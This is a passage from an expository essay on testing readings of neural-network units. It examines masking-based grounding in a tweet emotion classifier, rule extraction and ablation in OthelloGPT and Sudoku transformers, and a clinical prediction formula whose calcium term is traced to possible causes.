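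Two details support this. The program ranks grounds by the share of maskings that cause a flip, multiplied by a weight that is higher for rare words. In a set of 5,000 tweets, a word that occurs once gets about 11 times the weight of a word that occurs in half of them. "The" still ranks first in the first layer and "sad" tenth, so masking "the" must cause flips far more often than masking "sad". Also, in the second layer, the five neurons with the highest purity, all for anger, have the same five grounds, made up of "it", "that" and "s" in various positions. Five neurons that detect separate cues would be unlikely to have identical lists, though five near-copies of one neuron might. Masking other words in the same positions would show whether the effect is specific to "the".

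In the late layers, the words seem plausible but have little evidence behind them. Neuron 499 in the fifth layer has a purity of 1.82 for joy. Purity is the sum of two shares, neither of which can exceed 1, so the neuron must be active on at least 82% of joyful tweets. Geng and colleagues list only one ground for it, "today" at the start of a sentence, based on a single flip. Masking one word at a time didn't reveal what keeps the neuron active on hundreds of other joyful tweets.

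### What an F1 score of 0.499 means

Geng and colleagues also used the grounded keywords to identify sad tweets, and compared the keywords with EmoLex, a dictionary of words that people associate with each emotion. The dictionary method labels a tweet sad if it contains any word on the Sadness list. The grounded keywords scored an F1 of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for the dictionary.

F1 combines two shares. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are sad, and recall is the share of sad tweets that get flagged:

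F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 0.5 could mean that both are 50%, or that every flagged tweet is sad but two thirds of the sad ones are missing. Unlike accuracy, F1 gives no credit for the tweets that a method correctly leaves alone. Suppose 250 of 1,000 tweets are sad:

| Method | Sad tweets flagged | Other tweets flagged | Accuracy (sad or not) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
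| Flags 250 tweets, half of them correctly | 125 | 125 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| Flags everything | 250 | 750 | 25% | 0.40 |

The 0.8058 figure is the accuracy of neuron-based rules over four emotions, while 0.499 is the F1 of a word list for Sadness alone, so the difference between them does not measure the meaning lost in translation. The right comparison for the word list would be the F1 of the neuron-based rules for Sadness on the same tweets.

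Even so, a large loss is likely, since rules that match the network's accuracy should do much better than this on one of its main classes. The loss could have occurred at several points. The grounds come from only one of the last layer's 38 clauses for Sadness, although Geng and colleagues argue that the top clause accounts for most of the class's accuracy. A clause also requires about five conditions at once, while a word list flags a tweet if any word on it appears, so "not sad at all" counts as sad. Finally, the neurons may respond to things that no single word captures. The F1 score doesn't show which of these caused the loss, so it isn't evidence that the neurons' meaning can't be put into words.

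The lead over EmoLex is also less impressive than it looks. If a quarter of the tweets are sad, as in the table, flagging every tweet would beat the dictionary. EmoLex is also a general dictionary, while the keywords came from a network trained on this dataset. "Terrorism" is one of EmoLex's top words for Sadness, but in these tweets it is a ground for anger neurons. A word list made by counting common words in sad training tweets, without any network, would have been a harder baseline. Without that comparison, one can't tell how much of the improvement comes from reading the neurons.

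### How masking can mislead

People don't write tweets with masked words, so a network can react to the mask itself. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as "tumour". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the image changes the classification to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The errors are systematically biased towards one class, and the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. Masking one word should therefore distort the network's output less in a long tweet than in a short one.

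Their remedy leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear correction to its output scores, fitted so that answers on masked inputs match answers on the originals. A grounding test uses hidden activations rather than outputs, so someone would have to fit a similar correction for each condition.

How the words are removed also affects the result. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20% of words that an explanation method rated most important and removed the rest, either deleting them or replacing them with words from other texts. They then counted how often the chosen words preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. For one model and dataset, the chosen words did better 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, the choice of method moved five across their threshold for positive evidence.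 With deletion, the chosen words did worse than random ones in nearly a third of cases. Geng and colleagues make no such comparison with random sets, though one would be easy to add.

Masking words one at a time also has a logical weakness. Consider a tweet that contains both "sad" and "lost", and two possible formulas for a condition that is true of it:

| What makes the condition true | Mask only "sad" | Mask only "lost" | Grounds recorded |
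|---|---|---|---|
| "sad" AND "lost" | turns false | turns false | both |
| "sad" OR "lost" | stays true | stays true | neither |

When the condition needs both words, the test lists both, but a reader will probably assume that either is enough. When either is enough, the test lists neither. Tweets that contain only one of the words will correct this omission, but not the reader's mistake.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives a natural example: "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the predicted sentiment from positive to negative, so a single-word test would record "never" as positive, although it is positive only together with "fails". This may be relevant to the tweets, since "never" is among the top ten grounded words for Sadness.

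To find such combinations, Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, masks many words at once in planned patterns and fits a formula that includes terms for groups of words. Trying every pattern would take 64 runs for this six-word sentence and over a million for 20 words. SPEX assumes that only a few small groups matter, so it needs only tens of thousands of runs even for inputs with 1,000 parts. In one test, they explained the output of a DistilBERT model trained on movie reviews, but the same calculation could use a neuron's activation instead. It would still explain one text at a time, and it fails if many groups matter.

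Masking can't separate a word from its meaning, because removing "sad" from a tweet usually removes the sadness too. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) separate the two by rewriting the text. A language model proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that is true or false of any text. For each pattern, a second model edits texts so that the pattern becomes false but the meaning stays the same, and a third model checks the edit. If the classifier's prediction shifts after the edit, the prediction depended on the pattern.

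They first applied this to classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Of ten patterns that correlated with the answers in the data, a BERT classifier relied on nine and a RoBERTa classifier on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although it raised the odds of its associated answer tenfold in the data.

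On two sets of movie reviews, by contrast, a BERT classifier depended on none of the 13 testable word patterns that strongly predicted sentiment, once the rewrites preserved the meaning. The average change in predicted probability was below one percentage point. This result comes from a single training run, and a rewrite always changes something besides the target pattern. But it suggests that "sad", "depressing", "sadness" and "depression" in the last layer of the tweet network may be four examples of one meaning rather than four separate triggers. Replacing "sad" with "heartbroken" and checking whether the neuron stays active would test that.

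### Rules for the features of language models

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived rules mainly from a network's weights rather than by masking its inputs. They studied GPT-2 small, an early language model. In its attention layers, each token gathers information from itself and earlier tokens, dividing a fixed amount of attention among them. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of these layers and looked for rules that predict when a feature learned by the autoencoders is active.

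The simplest kind of rule is a skip-gram rule. In "If ... then", for example, the feature becomes active at "then" when "If" appeared earlier. A rule's strength depends on how much the later token attends to the earlier one and how much the earlier one promotes the feature. For each feature, the researchers took the 100 strongest promoters, paired each with the 100 tokens or features that attend to it most, and ranked the 10,000 pairs. The description is an OR of the top pairs, which makes it a DNF with two conditions per clause. In the first layer, the conditions are about tokens. In later layers, they are about other features, which themselves need to be explained in terms of tokens.

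A majority of the features can each be described well by about 100 of these pairs, though the results are poorer in later layers. That is long for one feature, and a clause that tested five such features would expand to ten billion (100⁵) clauses.

Rules that require a token to be absent are harder to find. One feature is normally active at "com" in a web address, because "com" attends to the "://" before it. If "twitter" appears in the address, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature, so the full rule is "web address AND NOT twitter". At least a quarter of the features in the first layer have a distractor like "twitter", and the share grows in later layers. Distractors appear in only 5–25% of the texts that match a feature's main pattern. To check that distractors cause the drop in activation, Friedman and colleagues added them to the beginning of texts, and the activation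 fell further with each copy.

A person looking at the texts that most activate this feature would see web addresses and have no reason to think of Twitter. Masking would not help either if it only removes words from texts where the condition is true, as in Geng and colleagues' formal definition. Finding a "NOT" requires adding words or starting from texts where the condition is false.

In *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a language model describes features in a small formal language. The language has terms for an exact string, all forms of a word, and a category such as colours. These terms can be placed in sequence, used as alternatives, or limited to a given context. For example, a feature that responds to times in the afternoon is described as "[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]". On features from GPT-2 and Gemma-2, these descriptions were about as accurate as descriptions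 in ordinary prose and much shorter.

The descriptions were also more repeatable. When the researchers described the same feature several times from different samples of text, they got identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, against 12.2% and 0% for two methods that write prose. The other two thirds of the comparisons differed partly because the language allows many ways to express the same pattern. The language is also less exact than it looks. Code can check for the string "p.m.", but someone has to judge what belongs to a category. Boggust and colleagues' system describes a feature for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift as "[:field musician:]", so a reader could reasonably expect the feature to respond to "guitarist" too.

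A language model prompted for a concept may also miss a simpler explanation. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), the model that judges features is given ten texts that strongly activate a feature. A concept counts only if it is the best explanation for at least six of them and no rule about exact words, names or punctuation is sufficient. Up to four of the texts may therefore be unrelated to the concept.

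Even a precise rule can get a misleading score if the test contains too few near misses. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a language model receives 30 tokens from a set and 30 from outside it, then writes a rule of at most 20 words, such as "starts with b". A separate query applies the rule to new tokens. The researchers note that sampling a fixed number of tokens from each group favours broad rules.

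The effect can be very large. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 tokens start with b, and a neuron fires only on 90 of these. On a balanced sample of 30 tokens that activate the neuron and 30 random ones that don't, the rule "starts with b" would misclassify one or two tokens and score an F1 of about 0.98. On the whole vocabulary, it would misclassify about 910 tokens and score 0.17. For letters, the researchers therefore calculate F1 on the whole test vocabulary. In some of their sparsest autoencoders, the neurons that best matched a letter did fire on only 9–70% of its tokens. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their test, which compares the texts that activate a feature most strongly with random texts that don't activate it.

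## Testing a reading where the true rules are known

Deciding whether an input fits a description such as "musician" takes judgement, but in a board game a short program can check whether a description fits a position. Many researchers therefore test interpretability methods on OthelloGPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 and trained to predict legal moves in Othello.

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal if the square is empty and the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes how OthelloGPT learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is only the list of moves so far, not the board or the rules. The probability it assigns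 to illegal moves stays low for most of a game but reaches 7.1% by move 58.

Replaying an Othello game gives the exact state of all 64 squares, so researchers can check a condition such as "D1 holds an opponent's disc" on millions of positions without relying on human judgment. But they know only the rules of the game, not the rules the network follows, so a reading that is correct about Othello can still misdescribe a neuron. At least one neuron in OthelloGPT follows a rule that is false in Othello.

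### Mine and theirs

An unsuitable vocabulary can make a simple network look complicated. Li and colleagues looked for the board state in OthelloGPT with linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to predict a fact about the input. Probes for "black", "white" and "empty" had error rates above 20%. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of layer 4 onwards (the eight layers are numbered 0 to 7). Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven other language models on Othello and found that they all learned the board layout too.

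In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues used the same vocabulary to describe single neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from 320 yes/no facts. Each square has five: whether it is mine, whether it is theirs, whether it is empty, whether the last move was there, and whether the last move flipped a disc there. Each tree is at most four questions deep, so it has at most 16 leaves (endpoints). A standard statistical method then divides the leaves into "on" and "off" groups, and the path to each "on" leaf becomes a clause.

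The raw clauses are awkward to read because the trees test one fact at a time. A path might include "NOT E2 is theirs AND NOT E2 is empty". Since every square is either mine, theirs or empty, Singh and colleagues rewrite this as "E2 is mine". They also shorten "E2 is theirs AND NOT E2 is empty" to "E2 is theirs". Both steps rely on the fact that a square has exactly one of these states, as well as on logic. A lone "NOT E2 is theirs" has to stay as it is, because E2 could be mine or empty.

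After rewriting, a clause can read like this:

C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine

The letter gives the row and the number gives the column, so these squares form a diagonal. The clause describes a position in which a move to C0 would trap the disc on D1, so anyone who knows Othello can recognise it as one reason why C0 is legal. Four questions are not enough to express every such reason, because trapping three discs takes five conditions (one empty square, three discs of theirs and one of mine). Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss clauses of that length.

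They measured how well each tree fits with R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the neuron's average)

In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons had trees with an R² above 0.7. This is a reasonable cut-off for finding rule-like neurons, but the rules that pass it can still have substantial gaps. For example, if a neuron outputs 1 in 500 of 10,000 positions and 0 in the rest, a tree that misses 140 of those 500 and has no false positives has an R² of 0.71. The DNF from that tree could omit a whole diagonal even though the tree passes the cut-off.

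### Switching the neurons off

A tree can predict a neuron's activation perfectly even if the rest of the network doesn't use that neuron. To test whether the neurons matter, Singh and colleagues used ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and observing what changes.

For each of the 60 squares where a player can move, the researchers chose two three-square patterns that each make the move legal. One was diagonal, the other ran along a row or column, and both were equally far from the centre. They randomly made one the target and the other the control. Then they found the neurons whose DNFs are true of the target pattern and set their activations to zero in two groups of positions, those with only the target pattern and those with only the control pattern. If the descriptions are right, the network should stop predicting the move as legal in the first group but still predict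 it in the second.

The table gives their results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block:

| After the neurons are set to zero | Target positions | Control positions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points | 2.0 |
| Average fall in the move's raw score (logit) | 1.85 | 0.68 | 2.7 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% | 4.4 |
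| Probability falls below 5% of its original value | 23.9% | 4.0% | 6.0 |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% | 10.1 |

The last row is good evidence that the neurons are related to the pattern in their description. Both groups involve the same move and have the same neurons removed, so general damage to the network should affect them about equally. But the network lost the move almost entirely ten times as often when the move depended on the target pattern.

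The same row shows that the network rarely depends on these neurons alone. In 92.3% of target cases, the move kept more than 1% of its original probability, and in 65.6% it kept more than 10%. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms must also contribute to the prediction.

The average probability also fell in the control positions, where the target pattern was absent, by half as much as it did where the pattern was present. Some of the neurons may respond to both patterns, since a DNF can contain several clauses, and Singh and colleagues don't mention excluding such neurons. It is therefore safer to read these neurons as "supports C0 when this diagonal makes it legal" than as "supports C0 only because of this diagonal".

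The tenfold ratio also depends on the choice of cut-off and squares. It shrinks as the cut-off becomes less strict, and it comes from a subset of squares that Singh and colleagues selected after finding poor results near the centre. Over all 60 squares, the strictest cut-off gives 5.8% and 1.5%, a ratio of about four.

Legal-move accuracy fell only from almost 100% to 99.8% in target positions. Accuracy is a poor measure of the damage because it counts an error only if an illegal move scores higher than a legal one. In one example, the raw score of a legal move fell from 8.56 to 4.05, cutting its odds about 90-fold. The prediction still counted as accurate because the illegal moves scored only about 2.19.

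*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids setting activations to zero because zero can lie outside a neuron's normal range, so performance may drop for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. It instead substitutes the neuron's activation on a different input. The objection to zeros is weaker for OthelloGPT, whose inactive neurons usually output values near zero. The choice of replacement may also matter less than the objection suggests. In the language models compared in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), groups of neurons were about equally necessary for their tasks whether researchers replaced their activations with averages or zeros.

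Compensation is harder to rule out. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents cases where later layers of a language model make up for much of what an ablated layer contributed, so the total effect looks small. Redundancy can also hide an effect. If either of two neurons is enough to promote a move, removing one changes nothing, just as masking "sad" changes nothing in a tweet where "lost" is enough. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites work showing that searches that disrupt one component at a time can miss components in such OR-like arrangements. A small effect is therefore only weak evidence against a reading, even though a large, specific effect is good evidence for it.

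### Replacing neurons with their trees

Ablation can show that a neuron matters without showing that its description is complete. Singh and colleagues tested completeness by substituting decision-tree outputs for the neurons whose trees had an R² above 0.7. They did this for groups of layers at once, leaving out layer 7 because simple rules explain it poorly. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, and its output probabilities changed little. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

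This is stronger evidence for the trees than R² alone. A tree with an R² of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation in its neuron unexplained. The network could have depended on that 30%, but apparently it mostly doesn't.

However, the replacements were the regression trees, which can output up to 16 different activation values. A person reads the DNF, which reduces those values to "on" and "off". The experiment doesn't show whether the network would still work if its neurons had only two values.

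The trees also receive the true board. If replacing neurons in an early layer damages the network's record of the board, a tree in a later layer still gets correct information and can hide the damage. Singh and colleagues also trained trees on the board as read from the network's activations, and those fitted about equally well, but they used the true-board trees in their later experiments. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 didn't meet the cut-off, so they stayed in place. The result supports the descriptions of the replaced neurons, but it doesn't show that rules alone could run the network.

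### A neuron whose rule is wrong about Othello

Singh and colleagues were automating a 2024 project whose participants concluded that OthelloGPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb for small parts of the board. One of the participants' examples is neuron 421 in layer 1, and a working note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, shows how they arrived at the neuron's rule.

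The investigation began with a single position. The network's board representation did not clearly classify square C4 after layer 0, but classified it as "theirs" after layer 1. Neuron 421 contributed to the change. It became active when A4 was played, and its output weights push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This fits the rules of Othello, where a disc on A4 can trap discs in the column below it. Trapped discs flip to the colour of the player who just moved, and that player is the opponent once the turn passes. The first proposed rule was therefore that playing A4 turns the squares below it to "theirs".

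The researchers then looked for games in which this would be wrong. A disc on A4 may instead trap discs along its row or a diagonal, leaving the column unchanged. Among 50 games, they found 13 in which at least one of B4 and C4 was not "theirs" after the move. In six of these, one of the two squares was blank, and the neuron stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one of them was "mine", and the neuron was active anyway. They revised the rule:

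IF A4 was just played AND B4 is not blank AND C4 is not blank THEN push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs"

In Othello this rule is false, because the pieces on B4 and C4 could be one's own. A person who knew the game and saw the neuron's most typical cases would probably write "B4 and C4 are theirs" instead of "not blank". That would be true in 37 of the 44 games in which the neuron fired, but it would misdescribe the neuron's condition. Later layers corrected all seven misfires, and the network represented the affected squares correctly by layer 4 at the latest.

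The researchers also traced how the neuron detects that B4 is blank. Three attention heads in layer 0 carry information about earlier moves to B4. If there were no such moves, neuron 377 in layer 0 becomes active and suppresses neuron 421. This mechanism makes the B4 condition much more credible than agreement with 50 games would alone. The evidence for the C4 condition is weaker, because only one of the six games had a blank C4 and the researchers didn't look for the mechanism. They also revised the rule to fit the same 50 games, so its perfect agreement with those games isn't an independent test.

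Even a correct rule can describe only a small part of what happens. The researchers estimate that this rule explains 20–25% of the change at C4 in the position they started with.

### Trigger and effect

The rule for neuron 421 has an IF part, which describes the trigger, and a THEN part, which describes the effect. Each part needs separate evidence. A DNF fitted to a neuron's activations describes only the trigger.

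Two neurons can have the same kind of trigger but opposite effects. The 2024 project identified many neurons that are active when the board contains any of several patterns that make a particular move legal. Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of that move by 1.5 percentage points on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. Switching off those in layer 7 raised the move's probability by 15 points, so the layer 7 neurons suppress the move that their trigger makes legal. The researchers guess that this evens out the predictions, since every legal move is equally likely in random games.

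A rule extractor could easily produce "IF this layer 7 neuron is active THEN G1 is legal". The rule might have almost perfect fidelity, since the neuron is active when G1 is legal. But a reader who took the neuron's activity to be the reason the network chooses G1 would have the direction backwards. Fidelity, purity and coverage all depend on when a condition is true, and none of them measures the neuron's effect on later computation.

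Singh and colleagues found a milder example among neurons that are active when the last move flipped the disc on G2. Of the four neurons whose activity best matched this trigger, two write "G2 is theirs" into the network's board representation, and the other two have different functions related to G2. Naming all four "G2 was flipped" would describe the trigger accurately but make the neurons look interchangeable.

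In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles and found 91 neurons in its last layer that each become active when only one digit can still go in a particular cell. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for that cell by nearly the same amount, rather than favoring the correct one. Earlier layers have already ranked the correct digit first in 98.8% of cases, so the neuron's effect is to make the network fill that cell next. The rule "only one digit fits here" therefore describes when the neuron activates but not how it affects the output.

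Their ablation used the other cell in the same puzzle as a control. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, they switched off the neuron or neurons for the cell the network was about to fill. The score of the correct digit fell by 11.4, while the score for the other cell rose by 0.7. The effect is much more selective than in the Othello experiment, probably because each cell has only one or two of these neurons, so there is little redundancy to compensate for their loss.

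A description of what triggers a feature in a language model may not cover the feature's effects either. The most common method describes a feature using the inputs that activate it most. According to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), this method usually captures the trigger better than methods based on the feature's influence on the output, but generally captures the effect less well.

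In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether 300 of the highest-scoring descriptions from OpenAI's early attempt to label neurons correctly described the neurons' activity and effects. The neurons were active on 64% of the test texts that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the texts that activated them. To test the effects, Huang and colleagues used tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's activation with its value on a different year and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the described concepts to the output. Newer descriptions predict activity much better, but the neurons' effects still need to be tested separately.

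### When the vocabulary has no short description

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied a smaller, six-layer network that plays on a 6×6 board, and described its sparse features rather than its neurons. For each layer, Zhang trained a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and reproduces the layer's neuron computation with a few active features at a time. Zhang then used decision trees to predict when each feature is active, based on about 700 yes/no facts about the game, including recent moves, the direction of flips and the number of pieces.

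The headline result is a steep decline. In the first layer, the trees explained 58.1% of features with an F1 score above 0.99, compared with 1.8% in the last layer. The published counts also allow a comparison with a less strict cut-off:

| Layer | Features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
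| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

With a cut-off of 0.90, the share falls until layer 3 and then rises again. The late layers therefore contain many features that a tree can predict fairly well but few that it can predict almost perfectly. These features can still be hard to understand, because most of the moderate fits in the last layer come from deep, complicated trees, as Zhang points out. The first layer, by contrast, has features such as "nobody has played on square 8", which takes one condition.

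The scores may also make the descriptions look better than they are. They come from equal numbers of positions where the feature is active and inactive, and such a balanced sample can hide many false alarms, as it did for the rule "starts with b".

To find out why some features were hard to explain, Zhang compared single trees with random forests, which combine the votes of 100 trees. A single tree scored above 0.9 for about 70% of features. Neither method scored above 0.9 for 13.1% of the transcoder features and 20.0% of the features from sparse autoencoders trained on the same network. Zhang concludes that the list of facts lacks what is needed to describe these features adequately.

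Because the list includes the state of every square, any concept that depends only on the current board, such as "a move to G1 is legal", can in principle be written as a DNF over the listed facts. On a full-size board, each square has 15–18 patterns that can make a move there legal, so the DNF would need about that many clauses. Zhang's trees are limited to ten tests in a row and may need many positions to learn each branch. Adding the single fact "G1 is legal" to the list would replace the whole formula. The vocabulary can therefore express such features, but not briefly. Features that depend on the order of older moves may be missing from it altogether.

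A natural-looking vocabulary can fail in the same way for the Sudoku network. A person would describe the grid cell by cell, but Kniazev and Fijalkow's probes for the digit in each cell were only about 80% accurate. Their probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box, which are the terms used in the puzzle's rules, were perfect in the middle layers.

Zhang's sparse features scored higher than Singh and colleagues' neurons, which Zhang attributes to neurons mixing several meanings. That may be part of the reason, but Zhang also used a smaller board, more than twice as many facts, deeper trees and a different score. The two studies also disagree about where in the network the rules are. Singh and colleagues found their most rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6 of eight. Deciding between these explanations would require applying the same trees and score to neurons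 and sparse features from one network.

Zhang also tested some features by intervening on them in six experiments, all on positions from a single game. In the most convincing one, Zhang swapped the activations of two first-layer features, "the last move was 32" and "the last move was 18". The total probability of moves that would be legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. Simply damaging the network could lower a probability, but it would be unlikely to raise the probability of exactly the move that the reading predicts.

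In another experiment, switching off a feature in one position raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%. A tree described the feature's trigger almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.991, yet the feature was making the network's predictions worse in that position.

### A hypothesis that failed

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) reports a plausible set of rules that failed a stricter test. The hypothesis was that individual neurons detect which discs a move flips. Each rule specified a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the end of the line. For example, neuron 1411 in layer 1 seemed to respond when a move flipped a diagonal line of discs ending at C2.

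The early evidence was encouraging. Maar had seen many neurons whose weights fitted such rules. In two randomly chosen examples, a single neuron of the expected kind caused the flip, and an ablation confirmed this in one of them. Maar then matched neurons to rules across 10,000 games, counting a match when a neuron's average activation was at least 0.17 higher when the rule was true than when it was false. Many rules had at least one matching neuron.

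For the main test, a program identified the rules that applied to each move, kept the neurons matched to those rules and fixed all the others at their average activations. If the rules described the whole mechanism, the network should still have flipped the right discs. Maar compared its accuracy with a baseline in which every neuron was fixed at its average. Keeping the rule neurons gave no better accuracy than the baseline, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that a large part of the network remained intact.

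Without that baseline, the accuracy of the rule neurons could have looked like partial success. Maar describes the result as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, and notes that the test covered only one family of rules and that the code may contain a bug. The matching criterion was also lenient, because a neuron can be more active on average when a rule is true and still be active in many other situations.

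The result is compatible with that of Singh and colleagues, who successfully replaced some neurons with trees but left the others working, whereas Maar silenced everything that wasn't in the rules. A network can have many neurons that follow readable rules and still depend on others that don't. In hindsight, Maar would have picked rules at random and checked their neurons in individual positions before running the large experiment.

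### A test protocol

These studies suggest a procedure for testing a reading of any hidden-unit condition, even in networks whose true rules are unknown. The "crosswalk" neuron from the scene classifier can serve as an example.

Before looking at new results, a researcher writes down one prediction about what triggers the neuron and another about the neuron's effect. The first might be that the neuron exceeds the rule's threshold in photographs with crosswalks and not in others, tested on a sample where the two kinds appear in their natural proportions. The second, which doesn't follow from the first, might be that the neuron raises the score for "street".

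An intervention can change the input to test what triggers a neuron, for example by editing the crosswalk out of a photograph and leaving the rest of the street alone, or change the neuron's activation to test its effect. When changing the activation, it is better to use the neuron's value from another real photograph than an arbitrary number. It is better still to predict both what should become more likely and what should become less likely, as in Zhang's swap of two moves.

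**Each test should have a matched control** that differs from the target in the feature named in the reading and in as little else as possible. For the input test, the control could be editing out a patch of ordinary road the same size as the crosswalk. For the effect, it could be making the same change to the neuron in street photographs without a crosswalk, where little effect is expected if the reading is right. Changing an equally active neuron with a different label would show how much damage any such change does. The results should include both the average size of the effect and the share of large effects, since these gave ratios of two and ten in OthelloGPT.

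Ordinary test cases may not distinguish between two readings of a rule, so it helps to look for counterexamples. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained transformers on variants of Othello, including one in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. When the line has one or two discs, this variant and standard Othello give the same result, so these positions fit both rules, however many are tested. A line of three distinguishes the rules because the middle disc flips only in standard Othello. For the crosswalk neuron, useful test photographs would show striped awnings, zebras and road markings that aren't crosswalks.

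If a counterexample leads to a revised reading, the revised reading needs to be tested on new inputs. For the neuron that responds to A4, this would mean collecting new games in which C4 is still blank when A4 is played, since that part of its rule is based on one game.

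## Finding out what a condition stands for in the world

Some conditions already name something familiar. For example, "maximum calcium above 10.1 mg/dL" refers to an ordinary blood test, and anyone with a patient's record can check it. A reader may still not know why it helps to predict high blood pressure, and researchers can't find out by intervening on the model. If they raise the calcium figure in a record and run the model again, they learn how the model uses the figure, but not how calcium is related to blood pressure, because the patient's actual calcium hasn't changed.

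### Calcium and high blood pressure

La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, wanted to find patients whose blood pressure stays high despite treatment. Up to a fifth of them may have primary aldosteronism, an adrenal disorder that doctors can treat but often miss. The model was not a neural network. The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, and trained it on the health records of 899 patients whose charts experts had reviewed. The formula adds up six terms:

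| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| More than one visit while prescribed three or more blood pressure drugs | 1.33 |
| Mean systolic pressure above 128.6 mmHg | 0.95 |
| Year-to-year variation in visits while prescribed two drugs | −0.52 |
| Median of at least 1.25 visits a year while prescribed four or more drugs | 0.49 |
| More than 40 mentions of hypertension in clinical notes | 0.42 |
| Maximum calcium above 10.1 mg/dL | 0.40 |

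The first term almost restates the diagnosis, and the next four also concern blood pressure or its treatment. Calcium stands out because it appears in no clinical standard for the disease, according to Cava Lab's *Interpreting a glass-box clinical prediction model of resistant hypertension*.

Because the model adds its terms together, high calcium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive answer. The model converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1 and flags patients who score above 0.40. If we take the calcium weight at face value, high calcium can raise a patient's score above 0.40 only when the other terms already give a score between about 0.31 and 0.40. Cava Lab also applied SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the inputs, and found that the calcium term picked out only a small number of patients.

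La Cava and colleagues then checked what else was associated with high calcium. Patients with resistant hypertension were more likely to have had a high reading, with an odds ratio of 4.4. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, where odds are the probability of something divided by the probability of its absence. High readings were also more common in patients with more days on prescription for two types of blood pressure drug, thiazide diuretics (odds ratio 1.5 per standard deviation) and beta-blockers (1.4). In the formula, high calcium has a weight of 0.40, which multiplies the odds of resistant hypertension by only about 1.5. Most of calcium's association with resistant hypertension therefore probably overlaps with the other five terms, three of which count visits on prescribed drugs.

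Diuretics can disturb the body's control of calcium, so Cava Lab suggested that a high calcium reading may mark patients who are actually taking their medicine. Health records show what doctors prescribe, but not reliably what patients take. The journal article is more cautious, and the researchers write only that they "suspect" either intensive drug treatment or an overactive parathyroid gland, which raises calcium and often accompanies hypertension.

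The associations were measured, but explaining them by medicine-taking is conjecture, because La Cava and colleagues report no pill counts or drug levels. The link with days prescribed is weak support, since the record already contains the prescriptions. If the suggestion is right, then among patients with identical prescriptions, those with high calcium should be more likely to take the drugs. The experts also assigned the diagnoses from charts, so medicine-taking could affect a diagnosis only if it left some trace in the chart.

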